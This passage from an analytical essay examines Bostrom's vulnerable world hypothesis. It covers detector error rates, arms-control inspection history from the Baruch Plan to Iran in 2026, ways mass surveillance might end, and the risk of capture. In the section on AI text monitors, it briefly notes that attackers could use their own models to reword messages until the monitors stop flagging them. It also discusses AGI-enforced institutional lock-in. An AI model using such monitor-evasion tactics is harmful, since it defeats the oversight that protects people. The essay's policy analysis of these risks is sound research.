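The record of safe inventions is much weaker evidence about future inventions. Suppose that each invention has the same unknown chance of being a black ball, and that every value of this chance is equally likely at the start. After *n* safe inventions, the chance that the next *m* are also safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000 safe inventions, the next one has a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, but the chance that the next 1,000 are all safe is only about 50 per cent. These figures would be higher for someone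 who began with the belief that black balls are very rare, and lower for someone who expects later inventions to be more powerful.

Near misses are another source of evidence, since people also survive them to report what happened. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Lundgren that the superpowers had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war, based on nuclear incidents during the Cold War. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the danger was very low throughout. These incidents involved governments, so they are weak evidence of what individuals would do with similar power.

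For individuals, the puzzle is why terrorists have not already killed far more people. Bostrom's critic infers that at least one of three things is true: mass destruction is harder than it looks on paper, the people who want it are less competent than we imagine, or existing prevention works better than we think. Aum Shinrikyo's failures support the first two explanations. Both would be less reassuring if AI made difficult work easier and gave poor planners better advice.

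### What would change the estimate

A larger laboratory trial with current models would be especially informative. If about 6.6 per cent of the control group succeeded again, the researchers would need roughly 500 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They should also include people with some scientific training, since a serious group would probably recruit them. Concern about a Type-1 vulnerability in biology should rise if AI greatly increased the number of people who completed a whole project, while concern about the near future should fall if AI again made little difference. The next generation of models would still need another test after a result of little difference.

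Evidence that well-resourced groups could use AI to design new weapons would also raise confidence in the hypothesis, and so would laboratory machines that could do the manual work for a beginner. Confidence would fall somewhat if scientists kept to their limits on mirror life research, particularly after the work became cheap. It would also fall somewhat if cheap protection against many pathogens at once became available.

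To study motives, researchers could count how many people who already have dangerous skills or access try to misuse them. This would be more useful than asking how many people say they want the world to end, because most of those people will never be able to bring it about. The results would still be limited to screened professions and to weapons much less destructive than a black ball.

Finding that every danger people now fear is manageable would not refute Bostrom's hypothesis outright, because it is about all future technology. One cheap and reliable method of killing millions would be strong evidence for the hypothesis, while each safe decade makes it only slightly less likely. It could therefore remain a serious possibility for a very long time.

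## Could surveillance and inspection be reliable enough?

If the danger may last for a very long time, a society that relies on monitoring needs to know how many mistakes it can tolerate. A monitoring system can miss an attacker or flag an innocent person, and making it stricter usually means it misses fewer attackers but flags more innocent people. A worldwide system also needs every state to take part, and the record of arms control since 1946 gives some idea of how hard that would be.

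### How few mistakes are allowed

If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, as Bostrom estimates, a world of 8.2 billion people contains 8,200 of them. If one success could devastate civilization, the system should let through fewer than one attacker on average, which means stopping more than 99.98 per cent. An average of one success would still leave about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. For a 95 per cent chance of no successes, the system would have to stop 99.9994 per cent.

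With about 130 million births a year, the apocalyptic residual would also gain about 130 members annually. Over a century, the system would face more than 21,000 attackers, and it would have to stop about 99.995 per cent of them to keep the expected number of successful attackers below one.

Suppose 8,200 of the world's 8.2 billion people are attackers, and a detector catches 99.9 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would miss about 8 attackers and flag about 8.2 million innocent people. That is roughly 1,000 innocent people for each attacker caught, so a flagged person would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of being an attacker.

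A thousand innocent people held for each attacker is ten times the ratio that Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept when jailing suspects. Reaching his ratio of a hundred to one would require cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent, and the authorities would still be holding about 820,000 innocent people.

The security technologist Schneier argues in *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* that false alarms make tests for such rare events useless. He is right if a flag leads straight to prison, but the test is still useful if a flag only leads to a closer look. The detector narrows the search from 8.2 billion people to 8.2 million, and a flagged person is a thousand times more likely to be an attacker than someone chosen at random.

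These figures depend on three assumptions, one of which is how rare attackers are. If attackers are rarer, the detector misses fewer of them but flags more innocent people for each one it catches. If only one person in 100 million would attack, the same detector would probably miss none of the 82 attackers, but it would flag about 100,000 innocent people for each one it caught.

The damage from a single success matters just as much. If each attacker could destroy only one city, and civilization could survive the loss of a hundred cities, stopping 98.8 per cent of attackers would be enough. Losing a hundred cities would still be terrible, but 98.8 per cent is a much easier target than 99.98 per cent.

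The figures are also based on screening each person once, but the High-tech Panopticon would screen people continuously. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each person each day, it would produce 8.2 million false alarms a day, and the average person would be wrongly flagged about once every three years.

### What repeated checks change

Combining several detectors can improve the results enormously, provided they make their mistakes independently. The table applies the same error rates to each detector.

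| Rule for flagging someone | Attackers missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per attacker caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags them | 8 | 8.2 million | 1,000 |
| Both of two detectors flag them | 16 | 8,200 | 1 |
| Either of two detectors flags them | 0.01 | 16.4 million | 2,000 |
| At least two of three detectors flag them | 0.02 | 24,600 | 3 |

Requiring two detectors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but doubles the misses. Requiring agreement from two out of three reduces both, and would meet the standard of less than one expected success. The rarity of the events alone therefore doesn't rule out reliable surveillance.

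The detectors' errors are probably not independent. A hobby chemist whose kitchen looks suspicious to one detector will probably look suspicious to the next. If the second detector cleared only nine in ten of the innocent people flagged by the first, 820,000 innocent people would still be flagged, which brings the ratio back to Bostrom's hundred to one. Misses are correlated too. If one attacker in a thousand used a method that no detector recognized, about 8 would get through however many detectors there were.

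Bostrom's panel of 100 random citizens, at least ten of whom must find the footage suspicious, is a repeated check of this sort. Its value depends heavily on how readily the citizens suspect innocent people. If each has a 2 per cent chance of finding an innocent clip suspicious, about 280 of the 8.2 million innocent people would reach the authorities. At 5 per cent, about 230,000 would, and at 10 per cent, about 4.5 million. These figures again assume independent judgments, but all 100 citizens would watch the same clip and might have read the same alarming news.

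### Learning from attacks that rarely happen

Engineers usually build a detector by giving software many labelled examples of what it should find and what it should ignore. *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*, a 2008 report by the US National Research Council, explains why this works for luggage but not for terrorists. Passengers often pack forbidden items by mistake, which gives the software plenty of examples. Inspectors can check the software's accuracy by planting test items and opening bags, including a random sample of unflagged ones to count the misses.

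Terrorist attacks are too rare to provide such a training set, and the council's committee knew of no data set that correctly labelled both terrorists and a varied group of other people. Software trained on records of past attacks would also not learn to recognize a new method, and a black ball is the extreme case because nobody has ever used one.

Software can instead look for anything unusual, but innocent people often do unusual things, such as travelling to new places, withdrawing large sums or phoning strangers. The more habits a system tracks, the more innocent people it flags. If it tracks 20 unrelated habits, and each looks abnormal in one person out of a hundred, about 18 per cent of people will look abnormal in at least one way.

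The council was more hopeful about searches that begin with a known suspect and about commercial fraud detection, which improves through constant use. It concluded overall that automatically identifying terrorists was neither a feasible nor a desirable goal for technology development.

Testing a surveillance system is as hard as training it. Investigators can estimate its false-alarm rate by checking a sample of the people flagged, but they cannot easily count the attackers it missed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it missed fewer than one attack in 8,200, testers would have to stage about 24,600 attacks, and the system would have to catch them all. Testers could stage only attacks they had thought of, and real attackers would be trying to think of others. Bostrom himself notes that a system might have faults that appear only after a period of normal operation.

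### What machines can interpret in 2026

When the council wrote, software that could read over 80 per cent of handwritten addresses counted as progress. General-purpose AI models can now describe what happens in a video clip, transcribe and translate speech, and judge whether a message sounds like a threat. They can often do this from a written instruction, without examples of the particular act. If scientists learned that glass, metal and a battery could make a bomb, an operator could tell the software to look for that arrangement the same day.

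This weakens the council's argument about training data and removes most of the labour that once made watching everyone impossible. It does not show that the error rates are low enough. Tests of such models typically report the percentage of correct answers on selected clips or questions. A system watching 8.2 billion people for 16 waking hours a day would interpret about 131 billion hours of footage daily, so even one false alarm per million hours would produce about 131,000 a day.

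Cost makes high accuracy harder to reach. Bostrom's $140 per person per year comes to about 2.4 cents per waking hour, which has to pay for the camera, transmission, staff and analysis. An operator on that budget would probably screen everything with a cheap program and use a better one to check whatever the cheap one flagged. The better program could clear innocent people who had been flagged, but it could not catch an attacker the cheap one had missed.

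Software that monitors text can read messages in many languages and recognize slang, but it could flag many harmless ones, because people joke about violence, write thrillers and argue about terrorism far more often than they plan attacks. An attacker who works alone may write nothing. Attackers with their own copies of similar models could also test and reword messages in private until the models no longer flagged them.

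### The Baruch Plan

Even a perfect surveillance system can stop attackers only in the countries that adopt it. A country of 90 million people, roughly the size of Iran, would contain about 90 would-be attackers at Bostrom's rate. If that country stayed out, a system that worked perfectly everywhere else would stop only 98.9 per cent of attackers worldwide. Governments have faced a smaller version of this problem with nuclear and biological weapons.

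The Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by advisers to the American State Department in March 1946, concluded that inspection alone could not keep nuclear energy peaceful. The same plant could supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess its owner's intentions. The report proposed that an international authority should own and run the dangerous facilities, including uranium mines. Any such facility in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

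In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations, with added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Under Baruch's timetable, foreign inspectors would have surveyed Soviet mines and factories while only the United States had nuclear weapons. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

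The authority would have monitored nuclear materials from the mine onwards, but it was never created, so American intelligence had to estimate Soviet progress from outside. In mid-1949 it thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris a few days later. Detecting a test from abroad was much easier than following the work that led up to it.

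Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan and how serious the American government was about its offer. Bostrom notes that most of the scientists who built the bomb favoured international control but by then had little say. The failure shows how hard it is to begin international control, because each side wanted the other to take the risk of going first. More accurate inspection would not have settled that.

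### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but created no inspectorate. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

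Western governments monitored the Soviet Union mainly with satellites and spies. They could see large buildings, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it. In 1992 a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson was able to visit, and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on a single day.

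The strongest evidence about the wider programme came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's scale. When British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, they saw equipment such as aerosol test chambers, though their hosts still denied making weapons. Inspectors might therefore have learned a good deal if the treaty had allowed earlier inspections. By then the programme had stayed largely hidden for about 15 years, despite employing so many people.

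The case bears on the biological black balls that worry Bostrom, because if satellites and spies could not establish what tens of thousands of people were doing in large, known institutes, they would have little chance of identifying a few people in an ordinary laboratory. Countries later negotiated rules for inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

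### Nuclear safeguards in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job, because a bomb needs scarce material that they can weigh and count. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons do not divert this material. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one year, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about ten days per facility.

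Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared, most of it reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and accounted for it correctly. Meanwhile, Iraq was building a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at other sites and partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. One of its methods used large electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had done. Western experts regarded the technique as obsolete, so hardly anyone was looking for it.

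After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers. They could go almost anywhere, seize documents and use aerial photographs. They uncovered most of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme and destroyed or removed its main parts. But they missed a 1990 plan to make a bomb quickly from the declared reactor fuel. Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

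By the late 1990s the IAEA had a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear programme and saw no sign that the country could still make weapons material. Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in late 2002. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own investigators reached the same conclusion.

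Inspectors in Iraq first missed a real weapons programme and later failed to convince governments that Iraq no longer had one. Absence is hard to prove because a government that already suspects cheating can take an empty site as a sign of good concealment. The intrusive inspections of the 1990s also followed a military defeat and took place under heavy sanctions, so they are weak evidence of what a powerful state would accept.

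### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iraq's secret programme led the IAEA to create the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. Under the protocol, inspectors visited three undeclared sites in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each (IAEA, 2025). The agency later concluded that three locations had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) identifies these as two of the sites with uranium particles and another site that had been extensively cleaned. In a reply that the IAEA circulated, Iran disputed the findings and blamed sabotage for the contamination. If the agency is right, inspectors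 found the traces more than 15 years after the programme ended.

By then Iran was limiting access. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, when the IAEA also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors still kept a close watch on the declared material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, and the agency had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The agency usually counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, so this would be enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment.

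Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. Newsday reported that by February 2026 inspectors had returned at least once to nearly all the undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February. In June, inspectors could visit only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The agency could not say where the enriched uranium was, and it did not know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. Satellite pictures had shown vehicles at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

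Little had changed by November. The agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, and its board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That is not a finding of diversion, and Iran denies wanting a bomb.

Near-daily inspections had accounted for almost all the declared material. The main problem was that the inspectors depended on a host government that could shut them out, and the war gave it a reason to. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and that Iran accuses its enemies of using inspection as legal cover for the strikes. The timing does not prove the accusation, but a government that expects bombs to follow an inspection report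 has less reason to let inspectors in, whether or not it is hiding anything. In late November Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

Inspectors cannot easily remove a state's fear that inspections will help its enemies attack it, because the location of a weapons plant is useful both for verifying a treaty and for choosing targets. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN arms inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Bostrom mentions a similar danger at sea. A former American admiral recalled a period in the Cold War when the United States could track Soviet missile submarines individually and might have been able to attack them at short notice.

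### Which black balls monitoring could stop

Monitoring is most likely to work against weapons that take a long time to make and require distinctive steps. Suppose a team needs a year to build a bomb, and the authorities have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing it each week. The chance that the team stays hidden for all 52 weeks is about one in 100,000. If one person could do the same work in an afternoon, equally watchful authorities would usually miss it. Scarce materials help for the same reason, so monitoring a bottleneck can achieve much with little intrusion.

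Imperfect surveillance could reduce the harm from a weapon that destroys one city at a time, since civilization might survive a few failures. With some pathogens, however, a single failure could kill billions. If preparing such a pathogen looked like ordinary biology, the authorities would need almost perfect detection in every country, and no experience with any monitoring system suggests that they could achieve it. Monitoring might still catch most of the attackers and delay the disaster, which would be valuable if a defence would soon be ready.

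When the danger comes from states, inspectors can verify an agreement that the main powers want to keep. They cannot force a nuclear-armed state to admit them, so Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario would remain dangerous unless rivals had already agreed on who would disarm first. In his "worse global warming" scenario, measuring emissions would be fairly easy, but getting states to cut them would be hard. Monitoring would not prevent an experiment that everyone wrongly believed to be safe.

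The monitoring staff are a harder problem. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a staff of 34 million would include about 34 such people. A more automated system with a staff of 340,000 would have about a 29 per cent chance of including at least one. Screening could lower these numbers, but even one such person might know how to hide an attack from the software. Independent auditors could catch some of them, as well as officers who spy for private reasons.

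Auditors would have much less power over a government that changed what the system searched for or exempted its own members. A detector searches only for the acts its controllers choose, so it offers no protection when the controllers are the attackers. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which rulers use automated police to kill much of their own population, though he thinks the same technology would often give them less reason to do so. Control can also pass to new people quickly. During the attempted coup of August 1991, according to accounts Bostrom cites, the plotters at one point held all three briefcases used to authorize a Soviet nuclear launch.

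## Could the surveillance ever be ended?

If plotters can seize a state's nuclear briefcases within days, others could seize a monitoring system, and the chance of this happening grows with every year the system runs. A system that ran for 20 years while scientists developed a defence would carry much less of this risk than a permanent one. Whether anyone could safely switch it off depends partly on its purpose.

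### Unknown dangers and known ones

Surveillance in a vulnerable world would alert the authorities quickly when somebody discovers a black ball, and would stop people from using dangerous technologies that are already known. In the "easy nukes" story, the authorities would have had to watch physicists before Szilard had his idea, and afterwards anyone who could get glass, metal and a battery.

Detecting unknown dangers might require watching relatively few people. UNESCO counted the equivalent of about 8.9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, or roughly one person in 850, and many of them work in fields with no obvious potential to cause mass destruction. If a known weapon is easy to make, however, preventing its use means watching everybody.

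Surveillance for unknown dangers could end at technological maturity, because little would be left to discover. Nobody knows how far away that is, and people might not recognize it when they reached it. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that researchers had probably established most of the grand principles of physics. Within two years, Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays and Henri Becquerel radioactivity. An authority that believed Michelson and stopped watching physicists would have missed the research that led to the atomic bomb. A permanent ban on research would also require monitoring, to check that everyone obeyed it.

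Technological maturity would not end the need to guard against known dangers. People would still know how to make every weapon they had invented, and there would be more such weapons than ever. The surveillance that guards against these dangers, which is the most intrusive part, therefore has no natural end. But scientists would by then also have found nearly every possible defence, so people would at least know which dangers they could not protect themselves against.

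### Four possible exits

Most people hope that affordable protection would make the surveillance unnecessary. The protection would have to work against the particular danger, reach nearly everyone and remain in good repair. A world with several open vulnerabilities would need protection against each. If there were ten, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of getting an adequate defence within a century, the chance that all ten would get one is only about 35 per cent. The authorities could still narrow the surveillance gradually, for example by no longer watching for a chemical weapon once everyone had protection against it.

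Surveillance could also end if people lost the dangerous capability. Bostrom says people cannot un-invent anything, but Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 paper that much of the skill needed to design nuclear weapons would disappear if states stopped designing them and the designers retired without training successors. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn from one another rather than from documents. Something similar happened with Fogbank, a secret material in an American warhead. When the government wanted more of it in the 2000s, there were few records of how to make it, and nearly all the experts had left. Recovering the method took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

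Fogbank was hard to make, which is why people could forget how. A Type-1 black ball has to be fairly easy to use, so it would probably depend much less on rare skill. The world could lose the ability to build "easy nukes" only by losing something as basic as batteries or glass, and a collapse on that scale would itself devastate civilization. Bostrom adds in a note that even such a collapse might not end the danger, because existing bombs could survive it.

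The world is permanently vulnerable in Bostrom's sense if it neither gains protection against the capability nor loses it. He suggests that protection against nuclear weapons may already be impossible. His definition leaves out changes in people's motives, which could make surveillance unnecessary even if the vulnerability remained.

Changing people's motives would have to work for every future generation as well as for people now alive. Suppose education or medicine reduced the apocalyptic residual from one person in a million to one in 10 billion. With 130 million births a year, someone in that group would still be born about every 77 years. That would be too many if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom thinks even a large reduction in the threat would probably require re-engineering human nature worldwide. Anyone with the power to do that could also use it to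 make people obedient.

A change in motives is a more realistic way to end surveillance when only a few governments pose the danger. Argentina and Brazil gave up their rival nuclear programmes and set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. Their good relations since then have reduced the danger, but the inspections continue. Inspecting nuclear plants, however, intrudes very little on ordinary people.

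The last way to end the surveillance would be to spread out in space. This would require settlements that could survive without supplies from Earth, and none exists today. If ten such worlds each had an independent 0.1 per cent annual risk of destruction, a given world would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one lasted that long. If the worlds had equal populations, losing one would kill 10 per cent of humanity, which is below Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation.

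Distance would protect the settlements from a bomb or an ordinary epidemic, but less so from hostile machines that could travel between worlds or from a war between the settlements. It would protect humanity as a whole rather than the inhabitants of any one world. People on Earth would be in as much danger from a pathogen as before, so they might want to keep the surveillance even if Mars could survive without them.

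### How a small risk adds up

Surveillance that continues because none of these exits is open has to keep working. If the annual risk of a disaster is a constant *h*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of avoiding the disaster for *T* years is

(1 − *h*)^*T*.

| Annual risk | Chance of avoiding it for 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
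| 0.5% | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If the annual risk of devastation were 5 per cent without surveillance, and the system removed 99 per cent of it, the remaining risk would be 0.05 per cent a year. Civilization would then have a 95 per cent chance of surviving a century, a 61 per cent chance of surviving a millennium, and a less than 1 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years. A very good system that never improves can therefore delay devastation for a long time, but not indefinitely.

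Lasting safety requires the risk to keep falling fast enough. The chance of surviving for ever is above zero only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total (and no single century makes disaster certain). Ord's example of a risk that starts at 1 per cent per century and shrinks by a tenth each century meets this condition, because the total is 10 per cent. If the risk were instead 1 per cent in the first century, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, the total would grow without limit. Disaster would then be certain eventually, but humanity would still have about an 87 per cent chance of lasting a million centuries, so a slow decline could be good enough for any practical purpose.

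### Is safety likely to follow?

Ord hopes that humanity is going through a short dangerous period and can reach the lasting safety he calls existential security. He put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have only a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries, so it is unlikely to last long unless the risk falls.

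In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad questions the hope that existential risk will fall. The "time of perils" is the idea that risk is high now but will drop to a very low level within a few centuries. Thorstad argues that people who think the present risk is high can claim that reducing it has enormous value only if this idea is true.

His simplest model gives every century that humanity survives the same value, *v*, and the same risk, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4*v* if *r* is 20 per cent. Removing all of the present century's risk raises it to 5*v*, a gain of one century's value. The gain is the same for any *r*, because a higher risk means that there is more risk to remove now but that the future being protected is worth less.

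The result is very different if the high risk is temporary, as in a "time of perils". Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century and later drops to 0.01 per cent. If the drop comes after two centuries, removing the present century's risk adds about 1,600 centuries to humanity's expected future. If it comes after 20 centuries, the gain is about 30 centuries. If it comes after 50, the gain is close to one century again, because humanity would almost certainly have died out before the risk fell.

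Thorstad examines several reasons to expect such a drop and finds them weak. One is that richer societies will spend more on safety, but he objects that the main model behind this hope ties risk to consumption, while the risks that most worry pessimists come from new technology. He also doubts that settling space would help soon enough, or protect people from the threats pessimists consider the largest. Others hope humanity will become wiser, but he wants evidence that this will happen quickly and that wisdom would be enough.

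He has not shown that the risk will stay high, and he is sceptical of high estimates of present risk. His objection applies mainly to the idea of using surveillance to keep humanity safe until a lasting defence is found. A century of monitoring that leads to a cheap defence could be worth almost any temporary sacrifice. If it leads to no defence, the monitoring protects the people who live through it and those born soon afterwards. They may number in the billions, so the benefit is still great, but it is much smaller than that of securing humanity's whole future.

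Ord and Thorstad discuss existential catastrophe, but civilization could recover from a disaster that only just met Bostrom's threshold. The model would therefore overstate how much future generations would lose in such a disaster.

### Capture over centuries

The same formula applies to capture, the takeover of a surveillance system by people who use it for their own ends. If the risk of capture is 0.5 per cent a year, a figure chosen for illustration, the system has a 61 per cent chance of avoiding capture for 100 years and an 8 per cent chance for 500. After about 140 years, it is more likely than not that the system has been captured.

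No historical record gives the true capture rate for a system that has never existed, but the lifespan of constitutions offers a rough comparison. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions written since 1789 lasted less than 20 years on average, which implies an annual chance of replacement of more than 5 per cent. Replacing a constitution can be an improvement, so this isn't a capture rate, but an annual capture rate of 0.5 per cent would still require institutions far more stable than most countries have had.

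Much depends on whether people can end the surveillance once they no longer need it. Suppose a cheap defence will arrive in 50 years. Until then, the annual risk of devastation is 1 per cent without surveillance and 0.1 per cent with it. Surveillance also brings a 0.5 per cent annual risk of permanent capture. The table shows the chance of avoiding both devastation and capture for 500 years.

| Policy | Chance of avoiding both for 500 years |
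|---|---|
| No surveillance | 60% |
| Surveillance that ends when the defence arrives | 74% |
| Surveillance that never ends | 8% |

On these figures, surveillance is better than none only if it ends within about 40 years of the defence's arrival, and permanent surveillance is far worse than none. These results depend on counting devastation and permanent capture as equally bad. They also depend on a defence arriving. Without one, the 1 per cent annual risk would continue, and an unguarded world would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500 years.

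Capture matters less if people can reverse it. Suppose the annual chance of capture is still 0.5 per cent, and a captured system has a 5 per cent annual chance of returning to honest control. An average capture then lasts 20 years, and over the long run the system is captured about 9 per cent of the time. That share rises to 91 per cent if the annual chance of recovery is only 0.05 per cent, and approaches 100 per cent if recovery is impossible.

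More likely, people could undo most captures but not all. If one capture in ten is permanent, the annual risk of permanent capture falls to 0.05 per cent, and the chance of avoiding it for 500 years is 78 per cent. Past tyrannies ended through foreign armies, freer neighbours and divided successors, and a worldwide system would weaken all three. Preserving the means of recovery, such as independent states and places the system does not monitor, may therefore help more than reducing the chance of capture.

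Even a brief capture could do irreversible harm if the rulers used the system to find and kill their opponents.

### How long institutions could be made to last

Institutions have usually changed because leaders died, successors disagreed with them and outsiders competed. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work people can, could remove these causes of change. They think AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values and build institutions that competently pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

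One argument that the surveillance could be permanent starts with storage. People forget and reinterpret what founders wanted, but computers can keep many copies of a text and correct any that change. Suppose each copy of a constitution has a one in 1,000 chance of being corrupted each year, and a computer then resets every copy to match the majority. With three copies, most would probably be corrupted in the same year at least once in a million years. With 11 copies, the chance of that happening in a billion years would be less than one in a million, provided the errors were independent.

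A preserved text still needs someone to interpret it in new circumstances. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do this consistently, and that preserved copies of earlier systems could check that their successors had not drifted. AI systems could also do the institution's work, so it would not depend on recruiting loyal people in each generation. If most of the world's economic and military powers supported the institution and gave it the means to defend itself, few outside threats could remove it.

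The argument is that such an institution is feasible, which doesn't make it likely. It requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their builders intend, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that for systems this capable. The builders could also make a mistake that the systems then preserve perfectly. But if the argument is right, nobody can rely on institutional decay to end the surveillance, even though such decay has often ended other regimes.

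This kind of stability could lower the annual risk that a well-run system is captured. It could equally lower the chance that a captured system recovers, so the outcome would depend heavily on who controlled the system when the technology arrived. In principle, the founders could preserve a rule under which AI systems would dismantle the surveillance once a defence passed a stated test, but they would have to write that test before they knew what the defence would look like.

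### Why quiet years prove little

Somebody has to judge whether the danger has passed, and successful surveillance and the absence of attackers would both produce quiet years.

Suppose officials think the world is equally likely to be safe, with no danger of disaster, or dangerous, with an average of one disaster a year without surveillance. If surveillance stops 99.9 per cent of disasters, a dangerous world would still have a 95 per cent chance of going 50 years without one, while a safe world would be certain to do so. After 50 years without a disaster, the probability that the world is safe would therefore rise only from 50 to 51 per cent.

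Foiled plots are better evidence, because a system that is stopping real attackers should be catching some. But the agency that runs the system usually holds the records and benefits from making the plots look serious. It can be hard to tell whether a man arrested with a few chemicals would ever have built a weapon. Other people may have given up because they knew they were being watched, and they leave no record.

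Relaxing the surveillance would give clearer evidence of whether the danger is real, but the test could be fatal. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and that if it is, disasters would occur once a year on average without surveillance. A year without surveillance would then have a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster if the danger is real, which makes the overall risk of the test 6.3 per cent. If no disaster occurs that year, the probability that the danger is real falls to about 4 per cent, so the officials would still have reason to worry.

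Relaxing the rules in one region first could limit the damage in some cases. This might be tolerable for a weapon that could destroy one city, though attackers from elsewhere might travel to the region. It would not work for a pathogen that could spread around the world after a single release.

Smallpox vaccination is a protective measure that was successfully ended. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Health workers then searched for further cases for two years, offering rewards for reports, before an international commission certified that the disease was gone. They could trust the result because smallpox produces a visible rash and has no long-term healthy carriers. A person who might someday use a black ball shows no comparable sign. Even after smallpox stopped spreading naturally, the virus remained in laboratories, and in 1978 an outbreak linked to one in Birmingham,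 England, killed a medical photographer.

Officials also have more to lose from ending surveillance too early than from ending it too late. The public will blame them if they end it and an attack follows, but nobody can prove that they kept an unnecessary system running for another decade.

One possible answer is to set the conditions for ending the controls before they begin. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose an international halt to the most advanced AI development until researchers have "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. They think this might take decades. Governments would enforce the halt by monitoring specialized computer chips, which is much less intrusive than watching everyone. Barnett and Scher still rate the risk of a harmful lock-in under their plan as moderate.

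The condition for lifting the halt depends on what researchers know, so it avoids the mistake of treating years without incident as proof of safety. But somebody has to decide when confidence is justified, and people who want to keep the controls could always ask for more research. Even if researchers learned how to build advanced AI safely, someone could still deliberately build it unsafely, so governments might need to keep monitoring the chips after lifting the halt.

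### Two American powers with expiry dates

Legislators often use a simpler device, an expiry date after which a power ends unless they renew it. The United States has tried this with two large surveillance programmes.

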